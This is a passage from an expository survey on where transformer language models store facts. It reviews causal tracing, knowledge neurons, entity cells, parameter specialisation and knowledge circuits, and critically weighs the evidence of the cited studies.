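The separate test of MLP outputs avoids part of this problem, because an MLP output contains only what that layer adds. However, when Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP layer at a time, the effect was generally negligible. Their figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, so the MLP peak "at layer 17" covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers, which makes it hard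 to interpret their result as showing that a fact is stored in one layer.

Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with windows of three, five and ten layers. The peaks were 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, and the single-layer peak at layer 15 was weak. They suggest that clean outputs from consecutive layers may keep corrupted information from passing through those layers, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. In the second case, storage or processing would be distributed across the layers in the window.

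The choice of corruption mattered even more. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for another subject, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the MLP effect had a clear peak near layer 16. With swaps, that peak was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original result was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak. But noise can also remove general information about the subject, so some of the original peak may reflect the recovery of that information.

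Even the importance of the last subject token depended partly on the measure. With noise, the total effect at that token was 1.74 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the gap in logits between the right answer and a wrong one.

An average over 1,000 facts can also hide differences between them. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately in GPT-J, restoring five layers at a time. For many facts, the effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually target in GPT-J. If each peak did mark where the model stores a fact, a substantial share of the facts would be stored outside the middle layers.

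### Attention in Qwen models

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but early attention layers had a more visible effect in these models than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these models.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further, so they don't count as a separate architecture. For each model, the researchers used 100 facts that it recalled correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

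Restoring activations in early MLP layers after adding noise had large effects in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had large effects, especially in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions. Attention made no clear contribution in the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on LLaMA.

To measure how unevenly the effects were spread over layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If $a_i$ is the average effect of restoring one kind of component in layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers, then

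$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2L \sum_i a_i}$$

With four layers, effects of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0, while effects of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75. In the small Qwen and DeepSeek models, the effect of attention was concentrated in the fourth layer. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the effects of both attention and MLPs were spread more evenly across layers.

A high score doesn't mean that attention matters more than MLP layers. If one attention layer had a tiny effect and the others had none, attention would score close to 1, while MLP layers with large and equal effects would score 0. Showing that attention contributes more requires comparing the sizes of the effects, and the tests give conflicting results on this. For each component, the researchers took the layer identified by the Gini analysis and froze its output in its noisy state, as Meng and colleagues had done with MLP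 layers. The table gives the percentage by which this reduced the restoration effect.

| Model | Attention layer frozen | MLP layer frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, the MLP layer mattered about ten times as much as the attention layer in Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can reach the same place through other attention layers. But the results would also make sense if early attention supplied information about who or what the subject is, and MLP layers used it to look up the fact. Restoring attention would then help a great deal, because it would recover the subject's identity, which the noise had destroyed. Freezing an MLP layer would still break the lookup.

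The researchers tested whether the pattern arose because attention has to assemble names that span several tokens. They repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, and attention remained prominent in the small Qwen and DeepSeek models. This is evidence against assembly as the full explanation. However, an attention head can also read from its own position, so restoring its output may still restore information about the subject rather than the fact.

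In their last test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. They then took the 50 words the model ranked highest and counted how many were close in meaning to words near the subject's name in Wikipedia. Zeroing the early attention layers' outputs greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models. The count measures how much the model associates with a subject in general. For Ireland, "Gaelic" could add to the count just as "Dublin" could, so the test doesn't show whether the model recalls the capital.

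Some models were exceptions here as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B depended on early attention, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both kinds of layer, and the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. The researchers could not find the cause. They could not distinguish the two groups of models by the size of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, or the size of the vocabulary.

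These results rule out a general claim that only MLP layers matter for recall at the subject's position. They are weaker evidence that Qwen models store their facts in attention layers, because MLP layers still played a large role in every model family in the freezing test. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also supports a mixed picture, reporting strong MLP effects in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and an important role for attention in the early layers.

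### What later work kept and revised

Researchers still use the key-value account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the formula and treats knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as "strong empirical evidence" that models store facts in MLP layers. The tracing results alone support the weaker claim that recall often depends on what MLP layers compute at the subject's position.

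That part of the 2022 result has held up fairly well. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two important sites in all the language models it tested, one at the subject's tokens and one at the end of the prompt. But attention mattered at both sites, as well as MLP layers. In models that accept speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found the largest MLP effects in the middle layers of the language component. Attention effects were smaller and more widely spread.

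The word "middle" is less reliable. Meng and colleagues used it for a peak about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, while Choe and colleagues described the important MLP layers in the same model as early. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", *ACE* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B relied on deeper layers than GPT-J did. The number of layers is also in doubt. Hochman and colleagues found that recall in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B usually needed several layers, often not next to each other.

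## Do single neurons store single facts?

In the narrowest version of the modular region hypothesis, each fact is stored in a few neurons. BERT-base, an early and heavily studied language model, has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. If four of those neurons held the link between Ireland and Dublin, correcting the fact could require changing only a few thousand weights.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

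Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store individual facts in BERT. This model fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they could give it prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with about nine prompt wordings per relation on average.

A neuron can have a high value without doing anything for the answer, so the researchers used a method called integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution. They set one neuron to zero and raised it to its normal value $\bar{w}$ in 20 steps. At each step they computed the gradient, which measures how fast the probability $P$ of the right answer changes as the neuron's value changes. The neuron's score is the sum of these small changes:

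$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

When only one neuron varies, this integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% normally and 34% with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.06. The score therefore estimates the effect of removing that one neuron, so a neuron will score close to zero if other neurons can compensate for its loss.

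For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these might respond to a quirk of the wording, so the researchers then kept only the neurons that appeared for most wordings of the same fact. They started with a cut-off of 70% of the wordings and moved it in steps of 5 points until the relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The average across all relations was 4.13. This is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off to get an average in that range.

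"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" lists two neurons for the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Most of the neurons it identifies are near the top of the network. It measures neurons only at the blank in the prompt, where BERT produces its answer, so some may help to express an answer that earlier layers have already found.

The filter can also keep neurons that aren't specific to one fact, because all wordings of a fact share a subject, a relation and an answer. A neuron that promotes city names in any sentence about capitals would pass as easily as one that responds only to Ireland's capital. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, which suggests that the selected neurons don't help with every fact. But two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons, about 30% of the average set. Chen and colleagues also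 dispute the filter's underlying assumption and argue that the neurons depend on the query as well as the fact.

Dai and colleagues then collected sentences from the web and hid the answers. The neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both its subject and its object, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. The two Irish neurons had an activation of 5.77 for a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 for one calling it the country's most iconic destination, so they evidently respond to more than the word "Ireland". But every sentence in that comparison was about Ireland, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would be as active for France and its capital.

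### What happened when the researchers changed the neurons

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31.17%. Setting neurons to zero that were chosen by how active they were, instead of by attribution score, reduced the probability by only 1.47%.

These are relative changes. If "Dublin" starts at 60%, a 29% reduction leaves it at about 43%, which may still make it the top answer. Some reduction was expected because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the fact that it occurred. About four of nearly 37,000 neurons had a large influence on the answer, but most of the probability remained without them.

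Those figures concern the target facts only. The evidence on other facts comes from two small editing trials. In one, the researchers tried to replace the answers to ten facts per relation. They left out neurons that many facts of the same relation shared, and changed the value vector $v_i$ of each remaining neuron as follows:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the model's word vectors for the old and new answers. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had these effects in 0% and 4.7% of cases, respectively. Dai and colleagues report little harm to other facts.

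This is evidence that the selected neurons are good places to insert an answer. It is weaker evidence that they stored the old one, because the edit writes the new word directly into neurons known to be active for the prompt, and does so eight times as strongly as it subtracts the old word.

In the other trial, they tried to erase whole relations by setting to zero the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gives the right words less probability.

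| Erased relation | Change in perplexity on that relation | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage was fairly specific to the relation. But the trial worked because many facts about birthplaces rely on the same neurons, which is hard to reconcile with each fact having its own neurons.

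### Neurons for grammar

If the method identifies stores of factual knowledge, it should give different results for things that are not facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with English grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for the neurons behind its choice between the two words.

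Niu and colleagues found one neuron for plural words and another for singular words. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". Suppressing it also made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", although the search had not used those words. By the measures they tried, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

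The plural neuron doesn't match the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is more common with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture which words tend to occur together, and they call what MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

I would separate two claims here.

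The grammar result is good evidence that a neuron can pass the test used by Dai and colleagues without storing a fact, but it gives no reason to think that facts are stored outside the MLP neurons. Those neurons could store both facts and grammatical patterns, since the link between "the capital of Ireland is" and "Dublin" is also a pattern of words.

### Small shifts and one-way edits

Niu and colleagues' other objections concern how much the neurons control. Suppressing the grammar neurons clearly changed the probabilities of words but rarely changed which word was most probable. BERT's accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points on the four sets of sentences they list. For facts, they cite an earlier comparison of editing methods, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest rate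 was for GPT-J and the highest for T5-XL, both on the same dataset.

A later neuron-level editing method did better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that its edits to GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 left unrelated facts intact more often than edits guided by causal tracing. The early method's low success rates may therefore be partly due to its choice of neurons.

Niu and colleagues also tested the single-layer editing method ROME. In one example, they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". In another example, they edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist when the prompt mentioned "tooth pain".

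They then ran both tests on larger sets of facts. The symmetry test reverses the sentence, and the synonym test rewords the answer. For example, if a person's field is now linguistics, that person should also be a linguist.

| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (synonym) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% (symmetry) |
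| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.79% | 25.17% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | 58.36% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital of | 100% | 33.40% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Capital | 100% | 33.64% (symmetry) |

A person who learned that Canada had moved its capital would pass both tests. A language model might fail the symmetry test even if it stored each association in a small region, because it could store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" in one place and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" in another, and an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. The Rome example is also a little unfair, because Rome already is the capital of Italy and the edit did nothing to change that. The synonym failures are harder to explain away, because if the edit had changed what the model associates with a toothache, a different name for the same complaint should have led to the same answer.

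### Entity cells

Dai and colleagues reworded the same fact, but Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, varied which fact about a subject the prompt asked for. They were looking for neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt asks about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

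They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities in Wikidata. The set contained 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, many of them films. They gave the models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. To put the neurons on a common scale, they compared each value with the neuron's average and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. If $z$ is the resulting value, the neuron's score is

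$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The score is highest for neurons that are strongly and consistently active. A neuron with values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 7, so it scores under 12. For each entity, the researchers took the highest-scoring neuron in the whole network. They used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable.

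In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-ranked neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the entities. The procedure ranked neurons from every layer, so it did not force this result.

To test whether recall depended on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. When the factor for Barack Obama's neuron was −3, the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1 to 0.123, on a scale that uses unfamiliar names as its baseline. Recall of facts about Donald Trump barely changed, at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test, which required recall to fall substantially for the matching entity without the model breaking down generally.

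A factor of −3 makes the neuron add the opposite of its usual output at three times the usual strength, whereas a factor of zero would remove its contribution. The experiment shows that the neuron can selectively disrupt recall of one entity, but the result at −3 doesn't establish that the model needs the neuron in normal use.

The researchers also tried to recover facts by activating a neuron when the name was missing. They replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then activated one entity's neuron there and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present.

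Activating an entity's own neuron recovered the answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when activating another entity's neuron or none. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities tested, and using several helped only one more. The gap in recovery rates is too large to dismiss, but the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, which they note may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

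### Names, typos and other languages

A neuron that responds to Obama the man would be more interesting than one that responds only to the letters "Obama". When Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspellings and other versions of his name, most led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. These checks in Qwen2.5-7B covered only a few names, but a neuron that responds to "Paris" in different scripts can't depend on one particular string of letters.

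In the full list of neurons, however, some entities share one. Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so some entity cells may respond partly to that last word. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

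The results also depend heavily on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B still had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons passed the suppression test. Because this version is the same network with further training, the comparison is more a test of stability than an independent replication. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects.

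Outside the Qwen family, far fewer neurons passed. In the table, a neuron passes if activating it restores at least 30% of the probability the right answer has when the name is present, and does better than the controls. The researchers could use up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Of those, passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
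| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In these four other models, different forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time, and the top neurons tended to be in deeper and more varied layers. Suppressing Obama's neuron in OLMo also affected recall of facts about Trump. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 differs from the other models. All 200 entities were popular, so the results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

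### Is an entity cell an address or a store?

Ireland was not among the 200 entities, but suppose it has such a neuron. The neuron's value vector is the same for every question, so it can't add "Dublin" for a question about the capital and "euro" for one about the currency. Something later in the network has to produce the different answers.

The value vector may already contain Dublin, the euro and other facts about Ireland, with later attention heads selecting the one needed to answer the question. In that case, the neuron would store the facts. Alternatively, the vector might only identify the country, and later layers would use it to look up the capital. The association with Dublin would then be stored in other weights.

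Both accounts would fit a model that loses every fact about Ireland when the neuron is suppressed and recovers several when it is active. Yona and colleagues favour something like the address account, saying that the neurons "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

One experiment could test whether the Ireland neuron stores the capital itself or is an address that later layers use to look it up. A researcher would activate the neuron at the placeholder X, but fix the output of every later MLP layer at that position to its value for an average entity. If the model stopped answering "Dublin", and gave that answer again once those layers could respond normally, the later layers would be supplying the capital and the neuron would be an address.

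If the model still answered "Dublin", the capital could be in the neuron's value vector or in the attention heads that read it. The researcher could then train a probe to find capitals in the value vectors of other countries' neurons and apply it to Ireland's. A probe trained without Ireland could reliably recover "Dublin" only if the vector contained information about the capital, so success would favour the view that the value vector stores it.

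Yona and colleagues report neither test, but the freezing experiment by Meng and colleagues in GPT-2 XL gives some support to the address explanation. If early neurons had already supplied the facts, restoring an early layer should have helped even with the later MLP outputs frozen, and it barely did. But GPT-2 XL is a different model, and the noisy outputs may have masked information that was already there.

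### Specialisation in twenty models

Neurons can be specialised to many degrees, from one neuron for each fact to every neuron serving every fact. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the degree of specialisation in 20 open models. They picked 525 subjects from Wikipedia, such as people, places and events, and had GPT-4o write ten multiple-choice questions about each.

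For each subject, they compared how active every MLP neuron was on its ten questions and on 50 questions about other subjects. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the difference and removed the value vectors of the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in turn, leaving the first five layers alone. If a model's neurons are specialised, this should hurt answers about the chosen subject more than other answers. Their score is

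$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{|\text{accuracy on other subjects after removal} - \text{accuracy on the chosen subject after removal}|}{\text{accuracy before removal}}$$

averaged over the five percentages. If a model starts at 80% and drops to 70% on other subjects and 50% on the chosen one, it scores 0.25.

Models with higher scores also answered more of the questions correctly (correlation 0.92). Larger models tended to be more specialised. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 with 14 billion. Scores were higher for popular subjects than for obscure ones. During the training of OLMo-2 7B, the score stayed near zero for the first 210,000 steps and rose clearly only after about 600,000.

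These results do not show that each fact has its own neuron. Removing 10% of a layer with 10,000 neurons means removing 1,000, and the questions cover everything about a subject rather than a single triple. Hong and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of superposition, in which neurons each help encode several things at once.

The correlation also comes partly from how the score is calculated. With four options per question, guessing gives 25% accuracy. A model that starts at 30% can lose only 5 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 80% can lose 55, so weak models have less room to score highly. This may explain the low scores early in OLMo's training, but it can't explain the 0.019 scored by the smallest Qwen1.5 model, which answered 61% of the questions correctly and so had plenty of room to score higher. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the neurons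 and to measure the damage, so the score may partly reflect those particular questions.

Hong and colleagues go further and claim that specialisation improves a model's use of knowledge. A correlation across models can't establish this, because stronger models also tend to be newer and trained differently. So they trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B further on web pages about ten popular subjects. In one version they updated only the value vectors that were most active for a subject. In the others they updated all the value vectors, all except the most active ones, or a random set of the same size.

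Updating the most active vectors worked best, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67 in LLaMA2 and from 0.72 to 0.77 in Qwen2. Updating random vectors gave 0.58 and 0.71. The specialisation score also rose, from 0.67 to 0.72 in LLaMA2 and from 0.124 to 0.133 in Qwen2. But the reported error ranges for accuracy are 0.1 to 0.3, larger than any of these gains. LLaMA2's starting specialisation score is also more than five times Qwen2's, although Qwen2 was more accurate. This contradicts the trend across the 20 models and may be a misprint.

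Even with tighter measurements, this design would not show that specialisation improves accuracy. The researchers controlled which vectors they trained, and specialisation and accuracy both changed as a result. Training the most active vectors could have improved accuracy directly and raised the specialisation score as a side effect. A stronger test would train models on the same data while pushing their neurons to be more or less specialised, then compare how well the models recall the same facts.

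## Are facts held in the connections between components?

An Ireland neuron can't by itself give "Dublin" for one question and "euro" for another, so other components must help produce the answer. According to the connection hypothesis, the connections between these components represent the fact.

### From "Ireland" to "Dublin" in three steps

In the three-step account from Geva and colleagues, early MLP layers enrich the vector at "Ireland", the relation then reaches the final position, "is", and later attention heads extract "Dublin". They tested this account in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout. An attention head gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights, so setting a position's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero and stops the head from reading it. For each model, the researchers used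 about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They stopped the final position from reading certain tokens in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject does. These figures may underestimate how much the model relies on each part of the prompt, because information can leak to other tokens or pass through layers outside the blocked range.

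For the enrichment step, the researchers applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This count includes loose associations, as does the similar one by Choe and colleagues. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok.

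To study extraction, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer added at the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers did more than pass on a word that was already at the top. But when the final position could not attend to the subject, an attention layer still produced the answer for 30.2% of prompts. Some of these cases may be due to leakage, and in others the rest of the prompt may have been enough for a good guess.

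Attention heads are part of the route to the answer, but they can also hold the link between subject and answer in their own weights. The researchers multiplied out each head's weight matrices to see which words it promotes for a given token. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds.

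### Contributions that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at what happens at the final position, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, including capital cities. Because the conversion from the residual stream to word scores is close to linear, they could estimate how much each head or MLP layer directly added to the right answer's score. For heads, they also worked out which tokens these contributions came from.

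Some attention heads read mainly from the subject and promote words associated with it, whatever the question. One promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers. For prompts about capitals, they promote roughly the same range of cities for every country. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also promote answers of the right kind, but don't favour the correct one.

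Suppose a subject head adds 2 points each to "Dublin", "euro" and "Gaelic", and a relation head adds 2 points each to "Dublin", "Paris" and "Madrid". Each head alone would leave its three words tied, but together they give "Dublin" 4 points and the other words 2, which makes "Dublin" about seven times as probable as any of them.

The model's other high-ranking words are consistent with this explanation. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is a country, but the wrong one for the Eiffel Tower, and Paris is the city where the tower stands.

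In the example above, the relation head adds 2 points to "Dublin" without containing anything about Ireland. It would add the same 2 points if the prompt were about France. If an experimenter removed this head and the model stopped answering "Dublin", the head would look like part of where the model stores the fact, even though it only supplied a list of capitals. Chughtai and colleagues found some support for this distinction. When they patched the top few relation heads, performance did not fall on average, and they conclude that these heads don't depend on the subject.

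The study doesn't measure how much each mechanism matters, and it describes the boundaries between the types of head as somewhat arbitrary. It also gives the connection hypothesis less support than one might expect, because the mechanisms' contributions are largely independent until the model adds them up. This makes recall less like a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

### How to build a knowledge circuit

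Yao and colleagues searched the whole network for the links that matter, rather than starting with particular heads. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and one MLP. Adding the input and output gives 410 nodes. An edge joins every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, so there are about 81,000 edges.

The search goes through the edges in order, sets each one to zero and scores the damage:

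$$S(e) = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o \mid s, r)$$

Here $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the subject, relation and object. If cutting an edge lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 40% to 39%, the edge scores about 0.025. If the probability falls only to 39.5%, the edge scores about 0.013. The search permanently removes any edge that scores below a threshold $\tau$, and the remaining edges form the knowledge circuit. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The edge that scored 0.013 would stay in the circuit at 0.01 but not at 0.02, so the threshold partly determines what the circuit contains.

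An edge gets a negative score if cutting it makes the right answer more probable, so the search removes edges that make the right answer less probable as well as those that have no effect. The search also tests each edge after it has already removed others. If two edges can supply the same information, it may keep only one, so the circuit could be missing a backup.

They describe in detail a circuit for "The official language of France is". "French" becomes the top word at the final position after the MLP in layer 17. That MLP receives input from two heads in layer 14. One is a relation head, whose output includes "language", and the other reads from "France". The second head's output already contains "French", so the MLP seems to strengthen an answer from the attention head.

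Yao and colleagues found that removing heads that read from the subject made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more probable. Removing relation heads raised the probability of words such as "a" and "that". This fits the additive account well, because the subject heads seem to help the model choose the right language and the relation heads seem to help it name a language at all.

### How good are the circuits?

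Yao and colleagues built one circuit for each of 14 relations, using a validation set of mostly facts the model already knew. They switched off everything outside each circuit and tested the circuit on the validation facts and a separate test set. Their measure, Hit@10, is the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the model's ten most probable tokens. The table gives their averages for GPT-2 Medium and six of the relations.

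| Relation | Full model, validation | Circuit, validation | Full model, test | Circuit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Person's native language | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
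| Average of all 14 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that less than 10% of the graph can preserve over 70% of the model's performance. Random circuits of the same size as theirs scored 0.00 on the test set. Their circuits have between 92 and 573 edges. If those counts are complete, even the largest circuit has under 1% of the graph's edges.

The test average is less impressive than it looks, because it depends heavily on relations where the full model did badly. The full model scored 0.16 or less on six of the 14 relations. On those six, the circuits averaged 0.36, compared with 0.08 for the full model. On the other eight, the circuits averaged 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the full model. The largest drop was for the colour inside a fruit, from 0.93 to 0.13.

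Some of the low baselines are also hard to explain. The paper lists 24 facts about capitals and reports that GPT-2 Medium has the right answer in its top ten for all of them, yet the model scores 0.00 on the capitals test. It also has the right answer in its top ten for 80 of 100 antonyms but scores 0.00 on the antonym test. The paper doesn't explain these differences. Because the baseline for capitals is 0.00, the test can't show whether the circuit generalises for that relation, which is the one in the survey's Irish example.

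Hit@10 is also a lenient measure. If a circuit listed ten common languages for every country, it would be right for many countries without containing any facts about them. This could partly explain the score of 0.75 for languages, as well as the circuit's improvement on the full model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the removal of noise. The search removes edges that compete with the right answers for one relation at a time, and the model may need some of those edges for other questions.

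Later work uses the same effect deliberately. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan et al., 2025) studies cases where a common association hides a rarer one, and proposes choosing the pruning threshold that best brings out the hidden answer. Pruning this way may recover something the model had stored, but the resulting circuit is no longer a neutral description of how the full model behaves.

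The random circuits are a weak control because a few hundred edges picked at random from about 81,000 would probably fail on any question. A circuit built for a different relation would be a better comparison, especially as Yao and colleagues found the same heads in several circuits. For example, one head in layer 7 appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies. The most useful test would be whether the circuit for capitals ranks "Dublin" above "Paris" for Ireland and below it for France.

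Even a circuit that passed would not show that the edges represent the fact. Cutting edges leaves the weights inside the remaining heads and MLP layers unchanged, and each MLP layer has thousands of neurons. The circuit also covers a whole relation, so the same edges have to produce "French" for France and "German" for Germany. The difference between those answers must therefore come from what the nodes compute.

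### The route and the store

Suppose two models had identical training except that one learned that Ireland's capital was Dublin and the other that it was Cork. The weights that made them answer differently would be the store for this fact. The route would be everything else that carries the question to those weights and the answer to the output. For example, an attention head that moves information from any country's name to the end of any question would belong to the route. Ablating either one could remove the answer, so ablation alone often can't distinguish them.

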